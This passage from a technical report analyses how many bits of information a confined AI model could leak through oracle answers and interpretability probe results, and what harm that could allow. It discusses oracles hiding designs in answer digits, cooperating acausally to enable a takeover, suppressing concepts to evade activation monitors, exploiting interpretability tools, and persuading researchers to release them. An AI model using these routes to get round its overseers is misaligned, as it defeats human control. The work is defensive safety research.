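Armstrong accepts that if this assumption fails entirely, the oracles can leak K bit by bit and the design gives no safety. If they care only slightly about later episodes, Alice can discourage leaking by asking questions with one clearly best answer, so that an oracle loses much of its current reward by choosing any other. A reader of *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the design, objected that he was simply assuming the AI would "play nice". Armstrong replied that designers choose the reward and can train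 the oracle one episode at a time. This helps, but a model trained on an episodic reward could still develop goals that extend beyond the episode.

Armstrong later described how even separate episodes might fail. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, he suggests that many low-bandwidth oracles could each contribute a fragment of a design for a dangerous AI, which would reward them all after taking over. Each would contribute because it expected the others to reason the same way. Whether real systems would do this depends on how they make decisions, what incentives they have and what precautions people take.

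### Designs that limit something else

The counterfactual oracle, the other design in Armstrong's 2017 paper, is meant to remove the motive for manipulation and puts no limit on the length of the answer. Occasionally, a random "erasure" event E prevents anyone from reading the answer. An automatic system then stores the answer and, once the true value F is known, scores the prediction o with a rule such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward whatever it said, and its episode ends before Alice reads the answer, so it gains nothing by including a message to her. Its best strategy is to report what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

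Armstrong tested this with another network that predicted company profits. When people could see a prediction, the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if a company was going to make 6 and the network predicted 6, the company made 7.8. The network trained only on erased predictions, and it learned to forecast what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast. The error in its published forecasts never fell below some minimum, because publishing them changed the profits.

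Alice has to define F precisely enough for the automatic system to measure it, and she must not ask again immediately after an erasure. One reader suggested that the oracle assume all its future answers would be erased too. Armstrong objected that the oracle would then be predicting a very unlikely world in which Alice is very frustrated. If the chance of erasure is 1 in 100, five in a row happen about once in 10 billion attempts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning.

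Leaving the length of answers unrestricted has its own risks. One *Contest* entry would have the oracle predict the most useful message Alice could send back from a week in the future. In the world where the oracle stayed silent, a hostile AI could take over during that week and write the message, which an accurate oracle would then pass on. Armstrong also thought two counterfactual oracles would be enough for the kind of cooperation he feared, because each could hide a complete design in the least significant digits of its answer.

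In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) limit what the human operator can pass on. The operator sits in a sealed room with the AI's screen, reads its text and enters rewards. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode and sets its remaining rewards to zero. By the time the operator can act outside, the rewards the AI tries to maximize are already fixed, so it gains nothing from influencing the outside world.

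The room consists of a glass box, where the operator works, surrounded by two near-vacuums and two concrete shells, with a Faraday cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a room could keep the operator from sending more than a chosen number of bits outside during an episode. The hardest route to block is vibration through the solid support that holds up the glass box. They propose to weaken the vibration and then mask it with noise.

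That limit applies only while the door is shut. The operator can later leave and repeat everything the AI wrote. The safety proof also concerns the long-run behavior of an algorithm that no computer could run in practice, and it assumes that accurate models of the outside world need more memory than accurate models of the room alone. Even if the proof holds, the AI has an incentive to give convincing answers rather than correct ones. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, suggest putting two debating AIs in the room, or rewarding an AI for improving the operator's predictions. If nobody knew a model's goals, the room would keep a researcher from passing on results during a session, but the researcher could still publish them the next day.

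### What an internals study would have to arrange

The low-bandwidth design requires a vetted list of answers, an oracle whose objective covers only the current episode, a check on each answer before the next question, and a box with no other way out. Some of these conditions are easier to meet than others in a study of a confined model's internals.

The keepers can easily vet every possible output of a probe that returns "yes" or "no", as long as they have thought about what they will do after each result. They cannot do this for an activation verbaliser that writes free text, because nobody can read every paragraph it might produce. The measures that Lampson described can close most other ways for information to leave the box. If the keepers follow Armstrong's suggestion that Alice run automatic tests on an answer before deciding whether to receive it, they must count a visible refusal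 as one more possible result.

The episode condition is harder to meet. Even if the keepers never reward the model for its probe results, its goals may extend beyond a single run. The section "Whether a model can choose what its internals show" covers whether it can choose its activations at all. If it can, erasing its memory between runs is not enough, because every run uses the same weights. Two runs, like Armstrong's two oracles, may each be able to work out what the other would send.

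A typical research project also fails the checking condition. Researchers run a probe, use the result to decide which layer to examine next, label some features there, trace an attribution graph and draw a conclusion from all of these results. They can check some steps independently before going on. For example, they can check a chemistry probe if they already know which test sentences are about chemistry. But they have no known correct answer to check against when the question is whether the model has a hidden goal. They can suppress a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, but that evidence comes from the same model and exposes the researchers to more information.

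The keepers could make a project meet this condition by dividing it into questions with independently known answers, deciding in advance what to do after each result, and checking each result before running the next test. This would rule out much exploratory research, and it would still depend on the assumption about the model's goals.

Alternatively, they could treat the whole project as one episode with one long answer. If it produces k results with N possible values each, the total has to satisfy

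k × log₂ N < |K|.

If the keepers estimate that the shortest dangerous message is 1,000 bits and want a tenfold margin, they can read at most 100 yes-or-no results over the entire project, however long it lasts. They don't have to assume anything about the model's goals or check each answer separately, but a mistake in that estimate could make the limit unsafe.

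## How much harm a few bits can do

To judge how safe a bit limit is, the keepers have to work out how the number of possible messages affects the chance of harm. With Armstrong's six-bit key, 31 permitted answers could make a correct guess 31 times as likely. The same multiplication works for other kinds of harm if the keepers know how dangerous each message would be when it hasn't been chosen to suit its reader.

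### From a number of bits to a chance of harm

Suppose that everything a reader sees from a confined model, over a whole project, amounts to one of 2ᵏ possible messages. Whether a message leads to harm depends on circumstances that the keepers can't fully predict, such as who reads it, what that person believes and what they have the power to do. Let b be a number such that each message, if someone fixed it in advance, would lead to harm with probability at most b. Then

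P(harm) ≤ 2ᵏ × b,

even if the model knows everything about the circumstances and always picks the worst message.

This follows from the union bound. For each of the 2ᵏ possible messages, the circumstances in which it would lead to harm have a total probability of at most b. The chance that at least one message would lead to harm is no more than the sum of these probabilities, which is at most 2ᵏ × b. In all other circumstances, every message the model could send is harmless.

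For example, suppose there are four messages and each would harm a different 1 in 1,000 readers. A model that recognizes all four kinds of vulnerable reader can harm 4 in 1,000. No model can harm more, because the other 996 are immune to all four messages.

The table assumes that b is one in a billion.

| Limit | Possible messages | Highest chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 1 in a billion |
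| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 bits | 1,073,741,824 | no guarantee |

At 30 bits the formula gives 1.07, which sets no limit on the chance of harm because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep that chance below some level d, keepers can allow at most log₂(d/b) bits. With the same b and a d of 1 in 10,000, that is 16 bits. A project with 100 yes-or-no results would need a far smaller b, about 1 in 10³³, to keep the chance of harm below 1 in 1,000. Armstrong's random key easily meets that condition if it is 1,000 bits long, since b is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but that value depends on the key being random and can't be assumed for a human reader.

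### The theorem behind the bound

The inequality comes from statistics. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses the problem of analysts using the same data to choose a hypothesis and then to test it. The paper describes a simulation by the statistician David Freedman in which a researcher picks the variables that seem to predict an outcome, then fits a model to them on the same data. The model looks convincing even when no variable is related to the outcome.

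In their theorem, an algorithm examines a random dataset and produces one of N results, which the analyst uses to choose the next analysis. For each result, that next analysis would mislead on some "bad" datasets. If each set of bad datasets has probability at most β, the chance of being misled is at most N × β. A result that takes k bits to describe has at most 2ᵏ possible values, so it is safer to base the next analysis on a short result.

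This report applies the proof by Dwork and colleagues to confined models, which they did not discuss. The reader's circumstances replace the dataset, the model replaces the algorithm, and the message replaces the result. The bad datasets become the circumstances in which that message leads to harm. The proof needs no changes, because it assumes nothing about how the data arise.

The statistician's way of finding b does not carry over. Suppose an analyst measures a classifier's error rate on 10,000 randomly drawn examples. If the analyst chose the classifier beforehand, a standard inequality puts the chance that the measurement is off by more than 5 percentage points at no more than 2e⁻⁵⁰, or about 4 in 10²². If the analyst first receives 30 bits of results about those examples and chooses the classifier accordingly, the chance is still below one in a trillion. The guarantee is strong because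 random sampling makes b tiny, and nobody has a comparable theorem about people reading probe results.

### Max-information

Counting messages ignores how much the choice of message really depends on the reader. Dwork and colleagues introduced max-information to measure that dependence. For circumstances X and message Y, it is the smallest k for which

P(X = x | Y = y) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(X = x)

for every x and y. In words, seeing the message never makes any particular circumstance more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it was before. If the max-information is k, the chance of harm is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be if the message and the circumstances were unrelated.

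This strict version of max-information can be large even for a one-bit result. Suppose the result is "yes" in only one of a billion equally likely circumstances. A "yes" raises the probability of that circumstance from one in a billion to 1, so the max-information is about 30 bits. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow a small error β, which they add to the final chance of harm. With that allowance, a result with N possible values has a max-information of at most log₂(N/β).

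For short results, counting gives a much tighter limit than max-information. With 10 bits and b at one in a billion, counting gives a limit of one in a million, while max-information gives about 1 in 500. Max-information is more useful when an output is long but hardly depends on the secret, as when software adds carefully chosen noise to its answers. As with the log₂ N cap, max-information limits add up over a series of adaptive queries, and later processing can't increase the max-information.

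In *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019) replace k with L, the leakage measure that Issa and colleagues had developed, and prove that the chance of harm is at most 2ᴸ × b. Since L is never more than log₂ N, this includes the counting bound as a special case. L is also at most log₂ of the number of situations the sender can tell apart. If a model can distinguish only eight kinds of reader, it can multiply the chance of harm by at most eight, however long its message is.

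Limiting mutual information gives a much weaker guarantee than limiting the number of messages, because mutual information is an average. If b is one in a billion, allowing only two possible messages (one bit) keeps the chance of harm to at most two in a billion. Limiting mutual information to one bit allows a chance as high as about 1 in 60, by a formula that Dwork and colleagues give.

### When the premise fails

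The bound relies on every message being nearly harmless if someone fixed it in advance. A working weapon design is dangerous no matter who chose it or why, so its b is the chance that a reader uses it. One such message can make the guarantee worthless. If 999 messages each have a one in a billion chance of causing harm and the thousandth has a one in two chance, the sum is just over one half. Even if dangerous messages are rare, the model can choose to send one.

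Keepers can remove such messages from a permitted list of answers but not from free text, where even a thousand bits is enough for the name of a compound or a line of code. Persuasive messages pose the same problem. The value of b has to cover the best message anyone could write for an unknown reader, so if some argument would persuade most people, b is high even when the model has no information about the reader.

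Even where the premise is true, nobody knows how to measure b for human readers. If n independent trials produce no harm, one can be 95% confident that the chance of harm is below about 3/n, so showing directly that b is below one in a billion would take about three billion harmless trials. The trials would also have to resemble the situations that matter, including those where readers are tired, ambitious or under pressure to release the model.

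The keepers might instead start from messages with a good record. Jessica Taylor's design for a "quantilizer" uses this idea. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes it as a safer alternative to a maximizer, which always takes the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of actions, such as what people would do, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction. If it picks from the top quarter, it is at most four times as likely to cause harm as the trusted source. The same limit applies to an adversary who chooses one of four actions drawn from that source, which amounts to two bits of choice.

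Suppose that 10,000 messages from a trusted source have led to no serious harm, which puts b below about 3 in 10,000. If a confined model could only choose one of 32 new messages (5 bits) from the same source, the chance of harm would be at most about 1%. With 4,096 messages (12 bits), there would be no guarantee. The design therefore allows only a few bits. It also doesn't cover a study of the model's own activations, because the results of such a study come from the model, not a trusted source.

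### A related proposal for untrusted oracles

Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, applies the union bound to an oracle that might pick an answer for its own purposes. Suppose a trillion answers would satisfy the user, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. Before asking, the user uses a hash function (a rule that gives each answer a scrambled number) to rule out all but about one answer in a billion at random. About 1,000 satisfactory answers remain. The chance that any dangerous answer remains is at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million, so the oracle almost certainly has no dangerous answer to choose.

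Fischer has the same difficulty with numbers. The user has to decide how many answers to rule out, which depends on how many dangerous ones exist, and Fischer admits it is unclear how to do this in practice. He expects a wide margin because a plan to take over the world is hard to devise and should be very rare among satisfactory answers.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that computer systems are normally insecure and that many ordinary plans would expose the oracle to theft by accident. Suppose a plan needs a database, and two common products would work equally well, but people often leave one of them unprotected. The oracle could do great damage just by choosing that one. If a fixed plan already has a 30% chance of exposing the model, then b in the bound is 0.3 rather than one in a billion, and one bit of choice could raise the chance to 60%.

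Others in the discussion of Fischer's post replied that the oracle chooses between whole answers that survived a random filter, and that these probably differ in many unimportant ways, so it doesn't get to choose the one detail that matters. This is a good defence of Fischer's design, but it doesn't help much with internals research, because researchers don't select their questions at random. They ask whether the model is deceptive, or whether it is safe to run again, so a single bit of their results is likely to be important.

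### Bits of optimization

People who study AI risk also use bits to measure how strongly an agent steers the world toward outcomes it prefers. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, finds the share that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and takes log₂ of 1 divided by that share. If only one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good, the agent has exerted about 20 bits of optimization.

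The bound on harm is consistent with measuring optimization in bits. If harm has a one in a billion chance under any fixed message, a model would need about 30 bits of optimization to cause it reliably. Choosing among 2ᵏ messages can supply at most k bits.

Bits measure how unlikely an outcome was, not how much it matters. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing the switch into either position takes one bit, so a one-bit limit would still allow the world to be destroyed.

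### The password counterexample

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, conjectured that observing n more bits lets a system steer the world by at most n more bits. To measure steering, he imagined giving the system a random goal, letting it act, and counting how many bits about the goal someone could learn from the outcome.

The conjecture holds in a simple case. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the system's action differs from a random bit, and 0 if they match. A system that can't see the bit can't influence the outcome, which is a coin toss whatever it does. If it sees the bit, it can choose the outcome, so one observed bit adds one bit of steering.

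The conjecture is false in general, and Wentworth published a counterexample that built on readers' suggestions. In it, a channel can carry a million-bit message only if the sender includes the correct random 50-bit password. With a wrong password, the channel delivers zero. A sender who has to guess succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so on average the channel carries about a billionth of a bit. A sender who has seen the password can transmit the full million bits, so observing 50 bits adds a million bits to what the sender can transmit.

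Seeing even one bit can greatly increase how much information a sender gets through. If a channel delivers a 1,000-bit number only when its last bit matches a hidden random bit, a sender who can't see the hidden bit gets about 500 bits through on average, while one who can see it gets 999.

The bound on harm still holds in the counterexample because it multiplies probabilities rather than adding up effects. Knowing the password raises the chance of opening the channel from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1. This is an increase by a factor of 2⁵⁰, the maximum the bound allows for 50 bits.

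There is also a true theorem close to Wentworth's conjecture. Touchette and Lloyd (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, studied controllers that try to make a system more predictable, and measured success by how much entropy they remove. They proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_closed is the entropy removed by a controller that observes the system, ΔH_open is the most that a controller acting blindly could remove, and I(X;C) is the information gained by observing. As their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, puts it in words, one bit of information improves on blind control by at most one bit.

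This theorem holds for the password channel. A sender who doesn't know the password can already make the outcome almost perfectly predictable, since the channel nearly always delivers zero. Knowing the password adds little predictability, but it lets the sender choose among an enormous number of outcomes. Harm depends on which outcome occurs, so the theorem doesn't protect the keepers.

A short output can have large effects. If 50 bits of probe results revealed the password to an outside network, or convinced someone to connect the model to one, the original limit would not cover anything sent over the new connection. A commenter on Fischer's post noted that an oracle can send one bit per question just by answering or staying silent, and thought that "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte" would "maybe" be enough to conquer the world. A kilobyte is about 8,000 yes-or-no results, and a large interpretability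 project could easily produce that many.

The password example also shows that the chance of harm depends heavily on what the model knows about its readers. The sender could transmit the same million-bit messages in both cases, but they were effective only when it knew the password. By Esposito and colleagues' bound, a model that knows nothing about its readers' particular circumstances can't raise the chance of harm above b. Each bit of relevant knowledge can at most double that chance, up to a total multiplier of 2ᵏ.

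To limit what the model knows about the researchers, the keepers can leave their names and internal plans out of its training data and test inputs, and choose passwords and readers at random after training. An adaptive project weakens these measures, because each new query depends on what the researchers found and thought about earlier results, so the model can learn something about them from it. General knowledge of human psychology is harder to withhold. A model can use it to find the message that works best on an average person, but b already has to cover that message.

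### Whether locks are special cases

Several readers of Wentworth's conjecture thought the counterexample proved little about the real world, because it relies on a lock. One wrote that if the whole world worked like that, we would have magic, since a short formula or gesture could produce massive results. Another described a button that opens or closes many doors at once. Whoever presses it chooses between only two states, and the builders of the mechanism did most of the steering.

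Someone else answered that a little knowledge often gives people a lot of control. For example, knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, lets people produce huge amounts of food and explosives. The first critic replied that this is knowledge of general laws, which people had to learn from many experiments, and that using it still requires knowing what is in the tank. Another reader worked through a toy world with reversible rules and found no limit on how many bits a short key could control, but only where the world was already set up to respond to the key.

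The critics are probably right that few short strings do anything remarkable in most of nature, and this is a reason to hope that b is low for a typical short message. But people in research organizations deliberately set up procedures in which a short signal from the right person triggers a large, prepared action. Passwords, payment approvals and product release decisions all work this way. So does the policy of releasing a model once a deception probe returns "honest", and the one-bit signal that triggers the release isn't secret.

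As the button example suggests, if a short message works by choosing among actions that people have prepared, the keepers can list those actions and decide which ones a result alone may not trigger. The list would not cover a message like the Haber catalyst, which any competent reader could use with existing equipment.

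## Whether a model can choose what its internals show

An oracle picks its answer from a list, and its keepers have to assume that it picks the worst one. Activations, by contrast, are by-products of computing the next word. If the model can't control what a probe finds in them, the bounds above greatly overstate the danger of internals research.

### The argument that activations are not messages

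The argument has three premises. First, the model does not represent the reader, so it has no information about who will see its activations or what that person will do. Second, nobody trained it on the reader's reactions, so training has not favoured activations that please or persuade people. Third, it cannot control the quantity the researchers measure. All three premises are false for ordinary chatbots when they produce text, because they respond to a particular person, developers train them partly on people's ratings, and their output is what the person reads.

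To send a message through a probe, a running model would need some control over the probe's result. It would also need to know something about the reader to tailor the message to them.

But training can shape results without the model choosing what its internals show. If developers reward a model whenever a deception probe returns "honest", training favours any weights that produce that answer, even if nothing in the network represents a reader. Only the premise about training rules this out.

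The argument is also only about manipulation, and it doesn't cover results that are dangerous whoever chose them, such as a weapon design.

### Four ways of studying a model

A model can't react to researchers who read its weights without running it, because the weights are only a file. Training has already fixed them, so researchers can do as many follow-up analyses as they like without affecting what the weights show. But the training texts probably included published work on interpretability, and some researchers fear "gradient hacking", in which a model influences how training changes its own weights. That would probably take much finer control than anyone has measured so far. Weights are also hard to interpret alone, and researchers need activations from actual texts to label features or trace an attribution graph.

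Researchers could instead choose a set of texts in advance, run the model once on each and save the activations. The model might be able to adjust its activations as it processes the texts, but it would have little basis for choosing what to change if they are ordinary news articles with no hint of who is reading or which probe will be used. It may still recognize a test, as signs of test awareness on a coding benchmark suggested. However, knowing that someone may be watching would help it much less than knowing which of thousands of possible directions they will measure.

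Adaptive queries are riskier only if they require new runs. Researchers with saved activations can choose each probe based on the last result without any information about those choices reaching the model. If they write new inputs, those inputs carry information to the model. A prompt that sets up a detailed opportunity to lie, for example, suggests that someone is looking for lies. Erasing the model's memory between runs stops it from comparing prompts, but a single prompt can reveal a lot. So the more closely researchers tailor their inputs, the weaker the premise that the model doesn't represent the person reading its internals.

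If the keepers use results to train the model, the premise about training is false. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have shown that fine-tuning can teach models to escape activation monitors. The feedback can also be indirect. If keepers train eight models and keep the one that scores best on a deception probe, they make a 3-bit selection for whatever produces good scores, which might be honesty or a flaw in the probe.

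### What models can do on request

The premise that a model can't control its activations is the easiest to test, and several groups have done so since 2025.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) first tested whether models notice changes to their activations. He recorded the activation pattern for a concept, added it to the model's activations during a conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the nine Claude models he tested, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most suitable layer and strength. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept.

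Lindsey then tested whether models can control their activations. He told each model to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely the activations on the copied words matched the pattern for aquariums. In all nine models the match was stronger after "think" than after "don't think", though in most it stayed above the baseline even after "don't think". Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. Merely including the word in a positive or negative sentence, such as "I often think about aquariums", had a much weaker effect or none.

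In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the text. Lindsey suspects the models were reusing whatever mechanism lets them talk about a topic when asked, which he notes may not require any awareness of their internal states.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) repeated the copying test on 25 open-weight models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. Every model could strengthen a concept on request. Nearly all could also follow a request to think about it at a given intensity from 1 to 4, and they had some control over whether it appeared early or late in the sentence. None could confine it to a particular layer.

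Bigger models were not better at this. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller and weaker models, had the highest overall score, and several recent models came near the bottom. In two versions of the Olmo model, the ability grew during ordinary training, although no stage was meant to teach it. Gemma 3 27B could hold a concept in its activations while factoring polynomials without losing accuracy, but the effect weakened on the hardest problems.

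When Kowalski and colleagues asked models not to think about a concept, most lowered its level in their activations to roughly what it was when nobody had mentioned it. Several kinds of monitor then usually missed it. The concepts were harmless, such as bread, and nobody had trained the monitors to resist this suppression. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found a weaker effect: suppressed concepts were harder to detect than ones the prompt mentioned, but much easier to detect than absent ones. The results may differ because Kowalski and colleagues read the activations only at the copied words.

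### Whether the models use access to their own activations

In neurofeedback, people watch a live measure of their brain activity and learn to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues adapted the method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025). They showed a model sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 according to the model's activations along one chosen direction. After up to 256 examples, they asked the model to imitate one of the labels.

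The model's activations moved clearly in the requested direction when it wrote its own sentence, but much less when the researchers supplied the sentence. Models had the most control over directions that had a clear meaning, such as morality, or that accounted for a lot of the variation in their activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can control only a small part of what happens inside them.

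Critics doubted that the experiment showed even that much. A model can work out from the examples that label 1 goes with moral behaviour and then write a moral sentence, which changes its activations as any moral sentence would. Lindsey thought even the effect on supplied sentences might be a by-product of the model preparing to write something like them, and he acknowledged that his own test had a similar weakness. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the task so that nobody could infer the target from the prompt, and it found no reliable control.

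To separate the two explanations, Baldelli and colleagues had one model write sentences while they measured another model's activations. A model with special access to its own activations should be able to move its own score further than an outside writer could. On their scale, 100 points covered nearly the whole range of scores on ordinary sentences. Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, but both moved other models' scores by similar amounts. The models had apparently learned which sentences scored well, which an outsider could also learn.

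The researchers then prevented the models from choosing their words. Each of ten models was given the same prepared sentence as its reply 30 times and saw its score after each reply. For comparison, other sessions showed random scores. Seven models had no measurable control over the score, and the other three had a little. The gap between a model's scores when it tried to raise them and when it tried to lower them reached 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. When the score came from a monitor for deception or another safety-related property, none of the eight models tested could lower it as instructed, and only Qwen3.5-27B could raise it, by about a point.

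These effects are tiny compared with those in the copying test, probably because "Think about bread" names the concept that the researchers measure. Most of Baldelli and colleagues' scores came from directions with no obvious name, and the model had to work out what to do from the scores or a technical description. Being good at one task doesn't seem to help with the other, since Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B were both near the bottom of Kowalski and colleagues' ranking.

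### Which activations a model can change

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, suggests why some activations respond to instructions and others hardly do. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say the word now or later. A few dozen of these directions are active at a time, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in activations. The researchers call this part of the activations a workspace, after a theory about the thoughts that people can report and direct.

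Instructions easily change what is in the workspace. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" was the top word at several layers. When it had to work out 3² − 2 silently, "nine" appeared, then "seven". Some of this is priming, because mentioning a concept without any instruction put it in the workspace nearly as often as asking the model to focus on it. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant reduced its presence, but telling it not to think about the concept had little effect.

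Another test compared the workspace with the remaining activations. The researchers asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. The word "python" became much stronger in the workspace, but a probe for Python code that read only the remaining activations hardly moved. Real Python code did move it. They found the same pattern when they asked the model to imagine a different verb tense, part of speech or capitalization. In all four cases, real examples moved the probe by three to six standard deviations, while the instruction moved it by about one or less.

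The activations that are easiest to put into words seem to be the ones a model can most easily change, which is a problem for internals research. A list of words from the workspace is easy to read, but a probe for a property outside the workspace may be harder for the model to influence. The evidence covers only four simple properties and may not extend to deception.

### From requests to unprompted control

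The copying experiments show that a model can sometimes change its activations independently of its text. They don't show that models do this unprompted or could use it to send a message. The researchers told the model what to think about and measured that same concept. A confined model processing a news article has no such instruction. It would have to guess that someone was measuring a property, work out which one, have a reason to change it, and succeed.

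The reward result removes one of these obstacles, since giving the model a reason to think about something worked as well as ordering it to. But the prompt still named the concept. The neurofeedback results are closer to what a model would face in an adaptive study. The effects there were very small, even though the model saw a score after every turn, and keepers have no reason to show it one.

Activations also change for innocent reasons, without any instruction to change them. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the same passage with different questions. The word "adjective" appeared in the workspace when the question was about parts of speech, but not when the model only had to supply the next word, even though that word was an adjective. A reader who saw the difference would learn which task the model was doing, and internals research is meant to reveal this kind of information.

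Researchers disagree about whether such tests overstate or understate the danger. Baldelli and colleagues see theirs as a way to estimate an upper bound, because they made the task artificially easy. Kowalski and colleagues call their results a floor, because they didn't train the models for the task or search for better prompts. Both descriptions are reasonable, so neither result is a strict limit. The models in Baldelli and colleagues' neurofeedback study had at most 32 billion parameters. A model that keepers had confined as too dangerous would presumably be much more capable, and it might also do badly on the tests on purpose. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' self-knowledge, concludes that models' access to their internal states depends heavily on context and that nobody fully understands why.

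### Interpretability tools as a channel for attack

In *Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel* (2022), Thane Ruthenis argued that a superintelligent model could attack the software that reads its internals, so it wouldn't need to fool the people who study them. These tools are complicated programs that process whatever the model computes. Such programs have flaws, and Ruthenis thought a sufficiently intelligent model would find some and produce activations that exploited them. He compared this to the malicious code that researchers have hidden in DNA to infect the computer that sequences it. If the tool's results fed into training, the model would gain a way to change its own weights. Ruthenis concluded that developers must align a model before it becomes superintelligent.

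One commenter objected that the argument assumed an actual superintelligence rather than a dangerous successor to current systems. Ruthenis agreed, but he worried that developers might not notice when a model became superintelligent. Another commenter expected systems much less intelligent than that to be deadly, in which case the argument has little bearing on the models people will have to deal with first.

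Someone else replied that engineers can build a narrow, well-defined interface with no security flaws. The channel that carries a tool's results is far simpler than the model or its training environment, so it is much easier to secure if its builders avoid error-prone programming languages and large pieces of outside software. People could still be tricked into breaking the security. An automatic rule, such as cutting the power when a tool detects a certain plan, avoids that problem because nobody has to read anything. Ruthenis conceded that such a rule would be fairly secure, but he thought a superintelligence would make sure it never triggered.

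The reply about narrow interfaces is convincing for linear probes, whose arithmetic the keepers can check in full. A large tool with many parts is harder to defend. An attack of this kind would also undermine the log₂ N cap, because if the model controlled the last program before the screen, that program could produce outputs that the keepers never counted.

Even if the interface is secure and has no software flaws, a model could still manipulate researchers through the results they see. Ruthenis considered a setup in which the model could affect people only through the results, and he expected it to produce whatever results would persuade them to release it. To do this, the model would have to know what the researchers want to see and control the measurement well enough to show it to them. In current experiments, models have shown only weak forms of that control.

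### When capacity is the right measure

The capacity of a result is the most information it could carry if the sender could produce any possible result at will. Keepers should assume the model can do this when results feed back into training, because training can push a result towards any value that people reward, over many more rounds than a person could follow. They should also assume it when they write new inputs in response to earlier results, unless they have good evidence, beyond tests on weaker models, that this particular model can't control the measurement.

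Capacity greatly overstates the risk of manipulation when the keepers choose their tests beforehand and read only weights, or activations recorded once on ordinary texts. If nothing in the weights or texts depends on the reader's circumstances, the results are equivalent to a message fixed in advance. The chance of harm is then at most b, the starting chance in "How much harm a few bits can do", even if the results run to a million bits. But b must cover all the results, including any dangerous facts the model learned, so this bound doesn't show that publishing everything is safe.

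Between these extremes, the amount of information a model can choose to send can be far smaller than the amount a result could carry. A score with 100 possible values can carry at most 6.6 bits. Baldelli and colleagues don't express their findings in bits, but the findings can be roughly converted if the scores follow a bell curve and the reader doesn't know what a given sentence would normally score. If Qwen3.5-27B used its 1.8 points of control to signal "yes" or "no", the reader would guess correctly about 51.7% of the time instead of 50%, which is about 0.05 bits of min-entropy leakage. If it pushed the scores of 100 unrelated sentences the same way, the reader would be right about 66% of the time. A reader who knew the normal scores could do much better, and a more capable model might be able to shift scores by more than 1.8 points.

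## Counting the bits in probe results

Researchers can report a probe's findings as a single word or as a file of more than a million bits, and the reader may need only the word.

### What one verdict carries

A verdict of "yes" or "no" has two possible values, so by the log₂ N cap it carries at most 1 bit. How much it tells the reader about the property depends on the probe's accuracy. Suppose half of all texts have the property, and the probe is right 95% of the time both on texts that have it and on texts that don't. Its verdict is "yes" half the time, so the entropy of the verdict is 1 bit. For someone who already knows whether the text has the property, the only uncertainty left is whether the probe has made an error:

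0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) = 0.29 bits.

The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. If only 1 text in 100 has the property, the same probe gives 0.04 bits per verdict on average, and about five in six of its "yes" verdicts are wrong.

A model that could steer its activations could still send a full bit through the probe's verdict, so the figure of 0.71 bits doesn't lower the cap. The probe is fixed arithmetic and makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same activations. Errors lower the cap only if they come from noise that the model can't influence, and even then the worst case improves little. If trusted software flipped 5% of verdicts at random, the min-entropy capacity would still be log₂(0.95 + 0.95), or 0.93 bits.

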